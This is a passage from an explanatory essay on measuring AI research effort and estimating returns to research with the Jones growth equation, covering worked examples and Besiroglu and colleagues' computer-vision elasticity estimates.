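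The number of authors is closer to what economists mean by effort than the number of papers, because one person may write one paper or ten. The two counts also grow at different rates. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the average number of authors on an AI paper rose between 1983 and 2023. If teams double in size while each researcher joins the same number of papers, a field needs twice as many people to publish as much, but the paper count doesn't reflect the increase.

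Counting authors still treats a first-year student and a leading scientist as equal. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) tried to correct for this by training a neural network on the publication records of machine-learning authors to estimate each team's human capital, meaning its skill and experience. They then matched the estimates to 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Their measure explained 60–80% of the variation in key publication outcomes, compared with less than 20% for standard linear models. This improves on a headcount, but success in publishing depends only partly on skill. Researchers at a laboratory with many chips can run experiments that others can't, so the measure may attribute some of the effect of better equipment to talent.

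Papers also appear after the research they describe. If a team does its research and improves the state of the art in 2024 but publishes in 2025, a yearly table that measures effort by papers records the gain in 2024 and the effort in 2025. A regression could then show no response to current effort, or even make it look as if progress attracts papers. Shifting every paper back by a year would help if the delay were constant and known.

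*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models. Only 18% of those available in full text gave the date of their tests. The median paper used models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The 10.45-point figure relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.5 points. The papers come mostly from applied fields such as medicine and law, so they provide little evidence about the delay at the frontier of AI research. They do show that a count of recent AI papers mixes work from several generations of models.

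Frontier laboratories publish only part of their research, so their research effort can grow while the number of papers they publish falls. Author counts are therefore a better measure of research effort for the 2010s, when much of the best work in vision and language was public, than for the 2020s.

### Staff, spending and computing power

Headcount is the natural alternative measure for laboratories. Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's staff counts that its headcount grew by 0.85 a year in natural logarithms between 2022 and 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. They say AI companies in general almost double their staff each year. Total headcount includes sales and legal staff, so it tracks research effort only if the share of staff doing research is stable.

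It also leaves out everyone who does useful research elsewhere, and laboratories build on plenty of academic work. Ho and Whitfill think this makes the measured response to effort too low, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff in a year, the outside research it relies on grows by 10%, and the two matter equally. Total effort then grows by about 48%. If algorithmic efficiency doubles in the same year, the ratio of log growth in efficiency to log growth in effort is 1 when effort is measured by the laboratory's staff, and nearly 1.8 when it is measured by total effort. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the correction could be smaller, because outside ideas may be less useful if nobody has shown that they work at the scale of frontier models.

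Headcount is an increasingly incomplete measure of research effort because it leaves out the work done by AI systems. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. More use also does not mean proportionally more research. But a study that measured OpenAI's research effort in 2026 by its number of employees would attribute any gains from these agents to better ideas.

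Spending measures people and machines in one unit, and it can grow very quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and puts growth in OpenAI's spending at threefold a year. But spending is a poor measure of quantity when prices change. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this with researchers by dividing spending by wages. The same adjustment for computers would divide spending by the price of a calculation. Because that price tends to fall, growth in spending understates growth in computing power.

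A company's computing bill covers more than research, because the same kinds of chips serve customers, train the final version of each released model and run the experiments researchers use to find out what works. Only the compute used for experiments, called experimental compute, counts as a research input here. Cunningham and colleagues say that laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to experiments, but give no exact share. They list the division of research spending between people, data, experiments and AI assistance among the biggest unknowns in the field.

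Leaving out the share of compute that goes to experiments can change measured growth considerably. Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's total compute spending as a stand-in for experimental compute. Total spending grew by 1.3 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.7-fold. If the share that goes to experiments falls from 60% to 40% in a year, as it might when a product becomes popular, experimental compute grows only about 2.4-fold.

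Outsiders are unlikely to get the figures soon. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments to more work with weak proxies. They suggest, among other things, giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves its algorithms. The experimenters would then know what the input was, though a trial at frontier scale would cost as much as a frontier training run.

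### Adding the inputs together

Until such trials exist, a study that has data on several inputs must combine them. The standard formula weights the growth of each input by its share of total cost:

growth in research effort = sum of (cost share of each input × growth of that input)

Cost shares are useful because they show how much each input contributes, if laboratories spend sensibly. A laboratory that could get more research by moving a dollar from salaries to chips would keep doing so until the last dollar spent on each produced the same amount of research. At that point, if doubling all inputs doubles effort and the laboratory cannot influence prices, each input's cost share equals the elasticity of total effort with respect to that input.

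Take an invented laboratory that spends $100 million on research in one year and $212 million in the next, at unchanged prices.

| Input | First year | Second year | Log growth | Share in first year | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | $60 million | $120 million | 0.69 | 60% | 58% |
| Researchers | $35 million | $42 million | 0.18 | 35% | 27% |
| AI agents | $5 million | $50 million | 2.30 | 5% | 14% |

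With the first year's shares as weights, effort grows by 0.59 in logarithms, or 81%, compared with 20% for headcount alone. But these weights don't reflect the rise in the agents' share of cost from 5% to 24% during the year. Economists often average the two years' shares instead, which gives 0.78, or 119%. The choice of weights makes such a large difference because one input grows tenfold.

For OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, the choice mattered much less. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute made up between 59% and 75% of research costs, with a central value of 67%. The central value, combined with their growth rates for compute and staff, implies that effort grew by 1.15 a year in natural logarithms, or a little over threefold. The ends of the range give similar figures, 1.12 and 1.19, because both inputs were growing quickly. Measuring effort by staff alone would have understated the growth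 rate by about a quarter.

The error from counting only people would be even smaller in older kinds of research. Besiroglu and colleagues report that equipment and software make up only about 4% of direct research spending at American universities, so the number of researchers there is a close measure of effort. It is a much poorer measure at a laboratory that spends two-thirds of its research budget on chips.

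The formula works best for modest changes. If researchers need both colleagues and computing chips, ten times as many people with the same computers will add much less than their share of cost suggests. The weights also assume that a laboratory can freely balance its spending between people and chips, which it can't do if it is unable to buy chips fast enough.

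## The growth equation that links effort to progress

A study that has one series for research effort and another for the technology level still needs an equation to connect them. Most work on AI progress borrows one from economics. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it for whole economies. Economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and write it as:

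g = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the technology level, I is research effort, g is the growth rate of A, and the Greek letters are constants. Growth rates are in natural-log points, so 0.69 log points a year means a doubling every year. θ is a scale factor that depends on the units of A and I. It would rise if something outside I, such as a better programming language, made all research more productive.

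### Duplication and difficulty

λ is the duplication parameter. It describes the effect of adding researchers at one moment, before their discoveries have changed the field. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because some of them run the same experiments or chase the same idea. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Other things can lower it too. If a laboratory has to hire less able people to double its staff, the headcount doubles but useful effort doesn't, and the estimate of λ falls. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research inputs that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

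β is the difficulty parameter. It describes how growth depends on what the field has already discovered. If β is 0.5 and the technology level quadruples, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

Past discoveries can make research easier or harder, and β captures the net effect. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) calls the helpful effect "standing on shoulders". Residual connections are an example from AI, since later researchers built language models on them. Jones illustrates the harmful effect with a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Tadepalli gives two examples of AI discoveries that researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

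Because β concerns percentage growth, it can be positive even when research is getting easier in absolute terms. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A gives the absolute improvement per year, which is proportional to A^(1−β) for a given effort. If β is between 0 and 1, a more advanced field makes larger absolute improvements with the same effort, but not large enough to maintain its percentage growth. If β is 1, absolute improvements stay constant, as with Clancy's cooks, who invent one recipe a year however many they already have. If β is above 1, absolute improvements shrink. Jones (2021) puts β at about 0.2 for chip density and about 3 for the American economy, assuming λ is 1. Many papers write φ for 1 − β, so a φ of 1 in those papers is a β of 0 here.

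### The steady state and the growth ratio

Suppose effort grows at a constant rate n. Taking logarithms of the law of motion and then following each term over time gives:

growth rate of g = λn − βg

Rising effort pushes growth up, and rising difficulty pulls it down. When g is high, the technology level climbs quickly, difficulty builds up faster than effort can offset it, and g falls. When g is low, effort outruns difficulty and g rises. Growth therefore settles where the two terms cancel, at βg = λn, or:

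g = (λ / β) × n = r × n

The ratio r is the returns to research. If r is 0.8 and effort grows by 1 log point a year, technology eventually grows by 0.8 log points a year.

Rearranging the last equation gives the simplest estimate of r, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. If algorithmic efficiency has grown by 0.6 log points a year while effort grew by 1.2, the estimate is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use this method because it needs only two average growth rates, which are often the only data available for AI. They regard the smooth historical pace of algorithmic progress as a fair approximation to a steady state, but they would not expect the approximation to hold if AI systems began to speed up research substantially.

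The value of r also depends on how a study scales A. If one study uses A and another uses A squared, the second series grows twice as fast, so its r is twice as large and its β is half as large, while λ stays the same. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A. Under that rule, A should be an exponential function of the ECI, and an r for the ECI can't be compared with an r for algorithmic efficiency without converting between the two.

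### What happens when effort doubles

Suppose effort has grown at rate n for a long time and then suddenly doubles. It keeps growing at rate n afterward, so it stays at twice its old path.

When research effort suddenly doubles, the growth rate of technology is immediately multiplied by 2^λ under the law of motion. The technology level itself doesn't jump, because it is a stock. While growth is above its steady rate of r × n, difficulty builds up faster than before, which gradually brings growth back down to that rate.

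To find the final level, solve the law of motion for A in the steady state:

A = (θ / g)^(1/β) × I^r

θ has not changed and g has returned to its old value, so doubling I multiplies A by 2^r. This is the level effect that Jones found for whole economies. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) has the same division in a model with saving and investment: the share of resources that goes to research changes the long-run level and the path to it, while long-run growth depends on population growth and the elasticities of idea production.

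The speed of the return is easiest to see in 1/g, the number of years in which technology would grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current pace. The equation for the growth rate of g implies:

yearly change in 1/g = β − λn × (1/g)

In the steady state, 1/g equals β / (λn). The gap between 1/g and this value shrinks at the rate λn, so it halves every 0.69 / (λn) years. β affects the steady-state growth rate but not how quickly this gap closes.

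For example, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so r is 1, and effort grows by 0.86 log points a year. That is 2.4-fold growth each year, close to how fast OpenAI's headcount grew between 2022 and 2025. Before the doubling, technology also grows by 0.86 log points a year.

| Time | Growth rate (log points a year) | 1/g (years) | Technology relative to its old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the doubling | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
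| Just after | 1.22 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 year later | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| 2 years later | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| 3 years later | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| 5 years later | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.87 |
| 10 years later | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.98 |

Growth jumps by 41%, from 0.86 to about 1.22. The gap in 1/g closes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.43 a year, so it halves in about 1.6 years. The technology level ends up twice as high as it would have been, and it is more than halfway to that gain after two years.

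Even with the same r, this timing depends heavily on λ. If λ and β are both 1, the lead over the old path after one year is 58%. If both are 0.25, it is 15%. In each case technology grows at a rate of 0.86 a year before the doubling and ends up twice as high as on the old path. A forecaster who knows r but not λ can therefore predict the eventual effect of a hiring surge, but not how much of it will appear within a year.

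Adjustment is also faster when effort grows faster, because the work done before the doubling soon becomes a small part of the total. Erdil and colleagues report that American research effort grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014. At that rate, with a λ of 0.5, half of the gap in 1/g would take 27 years to close, compared with 1.6 years in the example. Whitfill and colleagues' argument that rapid growth in computing power makes adjustment quick rests on the same arithmetic. However, the speed of adjustment depends on the growth rate after the change. If effort growth fell from 0.86 to 0.43 log points a year in the example, half of the adjustment to the slowdown would take 3.2 years.

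Under the law of motion, A^β rises by βθI^λ each year. A permanent doubling of research effort multiplies every later addition by 2^λ, so the technology level's lead over the old path keeps growing and never partly reverses. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas only limits how large the lead can get. The growth rate does rise and then fall back, and an analyst who mistakes it for the level might wrongly conclude that the field had lost part of its gain.

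By contrast, if effort doubled for two years and then returned to its old path, the lead would be 53% when the surge ended and 21% two years later, and it would eventually shrink to zero. The extra researchers would have brought forward discoveries that the field would later have made without them.

### When the growth ratio misleads

Dividing the two growth rates gives r exactly only when growth has settled at its steady rate. The ratio is too high if growth is still falling towards that rate and too low if it is still rising.

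A jump in effort can make the estimate of r too low or too high, depending on the dates an analyst picks. In the worked example, the true r is 1, and technology grows by 1.13 log points in the year after the doubling. An analyst who starts measuring just before the doubling finds that effort grew by 1.55 log points, which gives a ratio of 0.73. An analyst who starts just afterwards finds that effort grew by 0.86 log points, which gives a ratio of 1.31. Measuring over five years reduces the error, with estimates of about 1.0 and 1.1 respectively.

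A small λ makes the problem worse because growth takes longer to settle. Erdil and colleagues found this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program, measuring effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%, a ratio of 2.4, but their fitted model gave an r of about 0.8. They estimated λ at about 0.4. With that λ and effort growing at that rate, half of the gap in 1/g would take about eight years to close. Their data cover only 2013 to 2024, so growth in Stockfish's efficiency could have been far above its steady rate for the whole period.

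They also show that the ratio becomes accurate as λ gets large, provided that effort rises continuously. A large λ gives the latest and highest levels of effort so much weight that earlier effort hardly matters. But λ would often have to be well above 1 for this to help over a short period, and duplication usually pushes λ below 1.

If technology and effort have both grown exponentially, every combination of λ and β with the same ratio r fits the history equally well. The data can then be used to estimate r, but not the timing of technology's response to effort. American productivity is nearly a perfect example, with a correlation of 0.974 with research effort. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of this data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Separating them requires a period in which effort speeds up or slows down and technology doesn't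 immediately do the same, so a sudden hiring surge or a chip shortage is more informative than another decade of steady growth.

Steady growth can also be a poor guide to the future, even if the estimate of r is right. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) reports that American income per person grew at a nearly steady rate, by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Yet Jones (2021) attributes only about 20% of growth since 1950 to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in the model. The rest came from more education, a larger share of people doing research and a better match of people to jobs. Those changes raised growth for decades, but the share of people doing research can't exceed 100%. Multiplying an AI laboratory's staff by 2.4 every year for a decade would require more than 5,000 times as many people, and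 laboratories will meet similar limits long before then.

### If ideas do not get harder to find

If β is 0, past discoveries have no net effect on percentage growth, and the law of motion reduces to g = θ × I^λ. Doubling effort then permanently multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so the lead over the old path grows without limit. If effort rose steadily, the growth rate would keep rising too, by 54% every year with the λ and effort growth of the worked example.

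The best-known growth models of the early 1990s had a β of 0 and a λ of 1, as *Growth* (Jones 1998) explains, so they predicted that growth would rise in proportion to research effort. Moore's law contradicts this prediction, since chip density grew no faster after research effort had risen 18-fold. Duplication alone can't explain the discrepancy, because even with a λ of 0.5, growth should have risen more than fourfold.

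Some economists have tried to defend the idea that more research permanently raises growth. In their models, a larger population creates more kinds of product, and researchers spread out across them. Total research effort rises, but effort per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Raising the share of people who do research would still permanently raise growth. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, growth accelerates, and if it rises faster, research per product falls until only population growth sustains progress.

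The objection is strong for long-run theory, but the spread of researchers across more problems matters for AI even if the number of problems doesn't grow in exact proportion to the number of researchers. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many problems, the effort on each problem is unchanged, so steady progress on one benchmark is not evidence that its ideas are getting harder to find. Estimating β for one benchmark therefore requires measuring the effort that contributed to it, including useful work done elsewhere.

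### If effort stops growing

Growth slows if effort is fixed and β is positive, because with n equal to 0, 1/g rises by β every year. If effort in the worked example stopped growing instead of doubling, technology growth would fall from 0.86 log points a year to 0.60 after one year and 0.27 after five. Technology would still improve about 10-fold over those five years, compared with about 74-fold if effort had kept doubling.

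If effort and all other outside inputs are fixed, growth slows when β is positive, stays constant when β is 0, and accelerates when β is negative. Cunningham and colleagues call the last case "self-sustaining acceleration". In traditional industries, the evidence suggests that β is positive. AI could differ if better AI systems do more of the research, because effort would then rise as the technology improved, even if nobody hired more people or bought more chips.

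### Simplifications in the equation

The law of motion treats research effort as a single quantity, which assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems implausible for the hardest problems, where an extra thousand beginners may contribute nothing. The objection matters less when effort grows steadily and the mix of talent hardly changes than when effort suddenly doubles and a laboratory has to hire whoever is available.

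The equation also assumes that effort leads to discoveries immediately and that old knowledge never loses its value. Alston and Pardey criticised both assumptions when applied to farming. In the worked example, the time needed to run experiments and train a model has to be added to the 1.6 years. Algorithms don't become less effective with age as crop varieties do, although a new type of chip can make some old optimisations useless.

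Finally, λ and β may change as a field advances. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency, further research can at most double their efficiency. Early work on kernels could show high returns and a low β until almost nothing was left to gain. A β estimated from those years would then greatly overstate what the next doubling of effort could achieve.

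## Estimates that compare many benchmarks and research teams

When effort in a field grows smoothly, it is hard to tell how much of a slowdown comes from duplicated work and how much from rising difficulty. Comparing many benchmarks or research teams provides more variation for separating the two. Tamay Besiroglu worked on two such studies. One from 2020 follows whole fields over time, and one from 2022 compares teams that published in the same year. Their data end by 2021, so they cover AI research before ChatGPT and the largest increases in spending.

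### Research productivity in three fields

In the 2020 master's thesis *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Besiroglu asked the same question about machine learning that Bloom and colleagues had asked about chips and crops. The thesis covers 93 benchmarks in computer vision, natural language processing and machine learning on graphs (data about networks, such as links between people). Computer vision alone had 56 measures of progress, according to Clancy. In all three fields, progress did not visibly speed up as the number of authors grew.

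Besiroglu summarizes the fall in research productivity as between 4% and 26%. This range makes most sense as a yearly rate. Vision research grew about tenfold without faster progress, and if that took ten years, progress per author fell by about 21% a year, which is within the range. Research productivity would halve in 17 years at 4% a year, and in a little over two years at 26%.

The thesis also reports that researchers duplicate much of each other's work and that past progress helps later research. In the growth equation, these findings mean that λ is well below 1 and β is below 1. They are compatible with falling research productivity, which can decline even when ideas are no harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the number of authors rises tenfold. If difficulty didn't change, the rate of progress would only double, so progress per author would fall by 80%. If the rate of progress instead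 stayed the same, progress per author would fall by 90%, and rising difficulty would account only for the drop from 20% to 10% of the original level. The distinction matters because a laboratory can reduce duplication by coordinating its experiments, but it can't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

Ninety-three benchmarks provide fewer than 93 independent tests of how effort affects performance. If all the vision benchmarks are matched with the same count of vision authors, dozens of measurements of output share a single record of effort over time. A new method that happened to arrive while the field was growing would improve performance on many of these benchmarks at once, and the improvement would look like an effect of the extra authors.

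Authors are also only one input to research. Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask whether research productivity across the whole economy would still be falling strongly if research capital counted as an input too. In machine learning, including computing power would probably make the fall steeper. If authors rise tenfold and compute a thousandfold, and compute has a weight of 40%, total effort rises about 63-fold. Steady progress then implies a 98% fall in research productivity, compared with 90% when only authors are counted.

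Scores close to perfect can also exaggerate the fall in research productivity. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares spending on AI research and development, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The gains shrank from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, which the paper treats as evidence of diminishing returns. From starting scores of 44% and 90%, however, those gains would be 0.65 and 0.49 in log-odds, a slowdown of about a quarter, compared with more than three-quarters in percentage points. Research productivity would still have fallen, since spending grew nearly fivefold, but by less than the raw scores imply. A study of many benchmarks can check for this problem by repeating its analysis without the scores closest to perfect.

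### Comparing models from the same year

The 2022 study by Besiroglu and colleagues has a narrower subject and much better data on inputs. They used 136 of their 151 computer-vision models in the main regressions. Of these, 96 classify images from ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. The other 40 find and label objects in photographs from the MS COCO benchmark. They would have preferred to cover more fields, but many papers don't report how much compute they used, and some tasks have no objective measure of success.

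For each model, they needed three numbers. The first is the model's gain over a baseline, in log-odds. Machine-learning papers usually compare a new model with a few well-known older ones, so the baseline is the median score of the older models used in papers of the time.

The second number is the compute used in the model's final training run. They estimated it by counting the operations that the model's design requires or by multiplying training time by the speed of the chips. When they could do both, they averaged the two estimates.

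The third is the neural network's estimate of the team's human capital. Trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers, the network used data about a paper's authors to predict its citation count and the prestige of the journal or conference that published it. One layer of the network had a single unit, so the network had to reduce the data about each team to one number, which became the measure of human capital.

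The regression then has this form:

log(gain) = year effect + c × log(compute) + h × log(human capital) + controls

Here c and h are the elasticities of the gain with respect to compute and human capital. The controls record whether a model used extra training data and whether it reimplemented earlier work. The gain is a proxy for g, the growth rate in the law of motion.

The year fixed effect absorbs the technology level shared by all models from that year. Models from 2020 had both more compute and better methods than models from 2014, so without the year effect, the estimated effect of compute might include the effect of better methods. If models from about the same time share a baseline, the regression in effect tests whether those with more compute and stronger teams scored higher than their contemporaries.

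A second version adds a trend, measured in years since 2012. A trend in whole years would duplicate the yearly constants exactly, so if the equation was fitted as written, the trend can only reflect differences between models published earlier and later in the same year.

### The effect of doubling an input

The table gives the estimates from the version with a trend. The last two columns use the elasticities to show the effect of doubling each input while the other stays fixed.

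| Models | Elasticity to compute | Elasticity to human capital | Doubling compute | Doubling human capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (96) | 0.140 | 0.350 | +10% | +27% |
| Object detection (40) | 0.253 | 0.319 | +19% | +25% |
| Both tasks pooled (136) | 0.176 | 0.298 | +13% | +23% |

In the pooled estimate, doubling compute multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.176, or 1.13. Doubling human capital multiplies it by 2^0.298, or 1.23, and doubling both multiplies it by 1.39. Without the trend, the pooled elasticities are 0.145 for compute and 0.278 for human capital. The effect of human capital is less certain, since the 95% interval for the increase from a doubling, based on the pooled standard errors, is about 11% to 36%, compared with 10% to 16% for compute.

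These percentages apply to the gain over the baseline, and the effects are small in percentage points. If the baseline is 76% and a new model scores 78%, the estimates imply that the model would have scored about 78.25% with twice the compute, or about 78.4% with twice the human capital. Compute can still matter a great deal in practice because teams used such different amounts. Among the image-classification models, compute ranged over four orders of magnitude, and with an elasticity of 0.140, 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain 3.6 times as large.

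The estimates also imply that a team with half the human capital of its rival would need about 3.2 times the compute to make the same gain. This figure assumes that compute can replace human capital at the rate built into the equation. When Besiroglu and colleagues tested that assumption with a more flexible equation, the data supported it.

Elasticities measured this way depend on the baseline. For example, two models from the same year might score 78% and 79%, the second with ten times the compute. Measured from a baseline of 76%, the second model's gain is 52% larger than the first's, which implies an elasticity of 0.18. Measured from a baseline of 70%, it is only 14% larger, which implies an elasticity of 0.06. Taking the median of several baselines makes the choice less arbitrary, but using the best existing model as the baseline could give quite different numbers from the same papers.

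The human capital estimate has a similar weakness, which the authors partly acknowledge, because its measure has no natural unit. Doubling a team's citation-based score is not the same as hiring twice as many people. If a team's research ability were proportional to the square of its score, the elasticity with respect to ability would be 0.149 instead of 0.298.

The scale used to measure ability affects the answer to their main question, how much of a research budget should go to computing. If a laboratory spends sensibly, compute's share of the budget should equal its elasticity divided by the sum of the two elasticities. That gives 37% for the pooled estimate, and 29% to 44% across all their versions. With the squared measure of ability, the 37% would become 54%. Ho and Whitfill's guess for OpenAI was higher, at 59% to 75%. The gap could reflect a real difference between academic vision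 research and a frontier laboratory, or just the scale used to measure ability.

The results don't seem to depend on a few unusual papers. For object detection, the authors re-estimated the model for each of the 9,880 ways to leave out three observations, and most estimates stayed close together. For the larger samples, they tried a million random ways to leave out five. This test is weaker because it covers only 0.3% of the possible combinations for the pooled sample and could easily miss those that would change the estimates most. The human capital elasticity is also in line with the older American patent studies they reviewed, which covered other technologies and estimated responses to research effort ranging from 0.12 to 0.56.

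### Different time windows

Treating models from the same calendar year as contemporaries is a compromise. In a long window, later models benefit from ideas that earlier ones did not have, so the regression may overstate the effect of the inputs. A short window avoids this but leaves few models to compare. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with windows of 6, 12 and 18 months.

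| Window | Elasticity to compute | Elasticity to human capital |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.130 | 0.274 |
| 12 months | 0.142 | 0.263 |
| 18 months | 0.144 | 0.207 |
| Main table, 12 months | 0.176 | 0.298 |

The compute estimate hardly changes between windows, while the human capital estimate falls by about a quarter from the shortest to the longest. For image classification alone, the human capital estimate varies much more, with elasticities of 0.211, 0.350 and 0.184.

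The second and last rows should be identical, since both use 12-month windows. The elasticities for the separate tasks match the main table, so the discrepancy arises only when the tasks are combined. The paper doesn't explain it, but the log-likelihoods suggest a possible cause. A log-likelihood measures how well a model fits, and a number closer to zero is better. The log-likelihoods of the two separate models add up to −83.0. A pooled model forces both tasks to share the same elasticities, so it can't fit the same data better than the separate models do together. The main table's pooled model, at −95.6, is consistent with this limit. The appendix's pooled model, at −80.2, exceeds it, so it probably used fewer observations or a different specification.

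The authors report that a statistical test favoured pooling the tasks, but the main table shows a drop in fit from −83.0 to −95.6, which would normally count against pooling. It is therefore safest to treat the estimates as ranges. Doubling compute raised the rate of progress by roughly 10% to 13%, and doubling human capital raised it by roughly 20% to 23%, before allowing for sampling error.

### What comparing contemporaries leaves out

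The regression relates each model's gain to the compute and team that produced that model, so it assumes that the whole response is immediate. Testing for delay would require including earlier inputs, for example by checking whether a laboratory's compute in 2016 helps explain its results in 2018. Changing the window from 6 to 18 months only changes which models count as contemporaries. The compute estimates are similar across windows, which suggests that they aren't sensitive to the choice of comparison group, but this isn't evidence that the response to compute is fast.

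Benefits to other teams are missing too. Residual connections helped the team that introduced them in 2015, and then helped nearly everyone. That team's measured gain includes only its own benefit. The benefit to everyone else raises the technology level for all later models, so it is absorbed by the year effects. Comparing teams within the same year therefore can't measure this wider benefit, which is probably the larger part of what successful research contributes.

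The two pooled elasticities sum to 0.47, but this total is not an estimate of λ, because λ describes a whole field and the elasticities describe individual teams. If the number of teams doubled and each new team had the same compute and talent as the old ones, the regression would predict the same gain for every team. Whether the field moved faster would depend on how many teams found the same things, which the study does not estimate. The year effects also absorb the influence of past discoveries, so the study cannot estimate β, which is needed to calculate the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues later estimated those returns for computer vision by a different method, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. They called their conclusions tentative because the data were limited.

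Training compute is also not really a research input, because a model trained with more compute usually scores higher even if its designers discover nothing. The 2022 paper cites earlier work in which compute explained 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. The paper's compute elasticity therefore combines the benefit of running more experiments with the benefit of training a larger model, and for a single final training run the benefit of the larger model is likely to be greater. This makes the 13% figure an unreliable guide to what happens when a laboratory doubles its experimental compute.

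The authors discuss two other possible errors in the compute estimate. They counted only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. If trial runs add the same proportion of compute for every model, the elasticity is unaffected, but uneven proportions add noise that pulls the estimate towards zero. They also had to leave out papers that didn't report enough detail, and they suspect that teams with large and well-optimised training runs report more, which would push the estimate up. They expect this effect to be small, partly because compute varied so widely between models.

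### Newer data on many benchmarks

The nearest thing to an update covers far more benchmarks but doesn't estimate the response from them. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, much as a stock index combines share prices. They compared it with the computing power in use in the United States and the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research:

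output = productivity × computing power^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The exponents come from national statistics on what research organisations spend on pay, rather than from the benchmarks. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years adds one doubling of output every ten years. AI papers and patents have grown at that rate over the long run.

Their benchmark index grew much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk think one reason is a rise in AI's share of all computing, which their model holds constant. They note that Nvidia's revenue grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The growth in training compute supports their explanation. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months in those years, and with an exponent of 0.2, that implies output doubling every 2.5 years.

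This is a useful check on the orders of magnitude, but it is weak evidence about the elasticity. The benchmark index has only 14 yearly observations, and the explanation works only after replacing one measure of computing power with another. The index also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so some of its growth reflects research activity rather than better AI systems. The equation relates each year's output to the same year's inputs, so it assumes an immediate response, as the 2022 study does.

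Other recent work has better data on benchmark scores but less on research effort. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks five major benchmarks from 2020 to 2025. The best scores rose on all five and passed 90% at different times. Both patterns make the effect of research effort harder to estimate. When benchmarks rise together, including a constant for each year removes much of the movement in scores, and when they saturate at different times, the set of informative benchmarks keeps changing. Epoch AI's framework for linking benchmarks handles the changing set better. Epoch AI used it to estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a figure that measures research output but not effort.

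Anyone repeating the 2022 study for today's leading models would face secrecy about training compute. They would also have to judge the contribution of AI agents, which have no publication record for a neural network to learn from.

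## Estimates from the history of a single field or of AI as a whole

Unlike a comparison of teams from the same year, a field's history can be used to estimate β if someone recorded both progress and effort for long enough. Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to the American economy, a chess program and four other kinds of software. They also compared four ways of fitting it, which differ mainly in how much data they need.

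### Four ways to fit the growth equation

| Method | What it needs | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Growth ratio | Average growth rates of technology and effort | Growth has not settled at its steady rate |
| Log-linear regression | Frequent data on a technology that keeps improving | Progress pauses, or technology and effort rise in step |
| Maximum likelihood | Frequent data and a realistic model of chance | The model of chance is wrong |
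| Bayesian inference | As little as one growth rate, plus a starting range for each parameter | The starting ranges largely decide the answer |

The growth ratio gives r but not λ or β. For the American economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of 0.27. Maximum likelihood gives about 0.25, so the growth ratio works well there.

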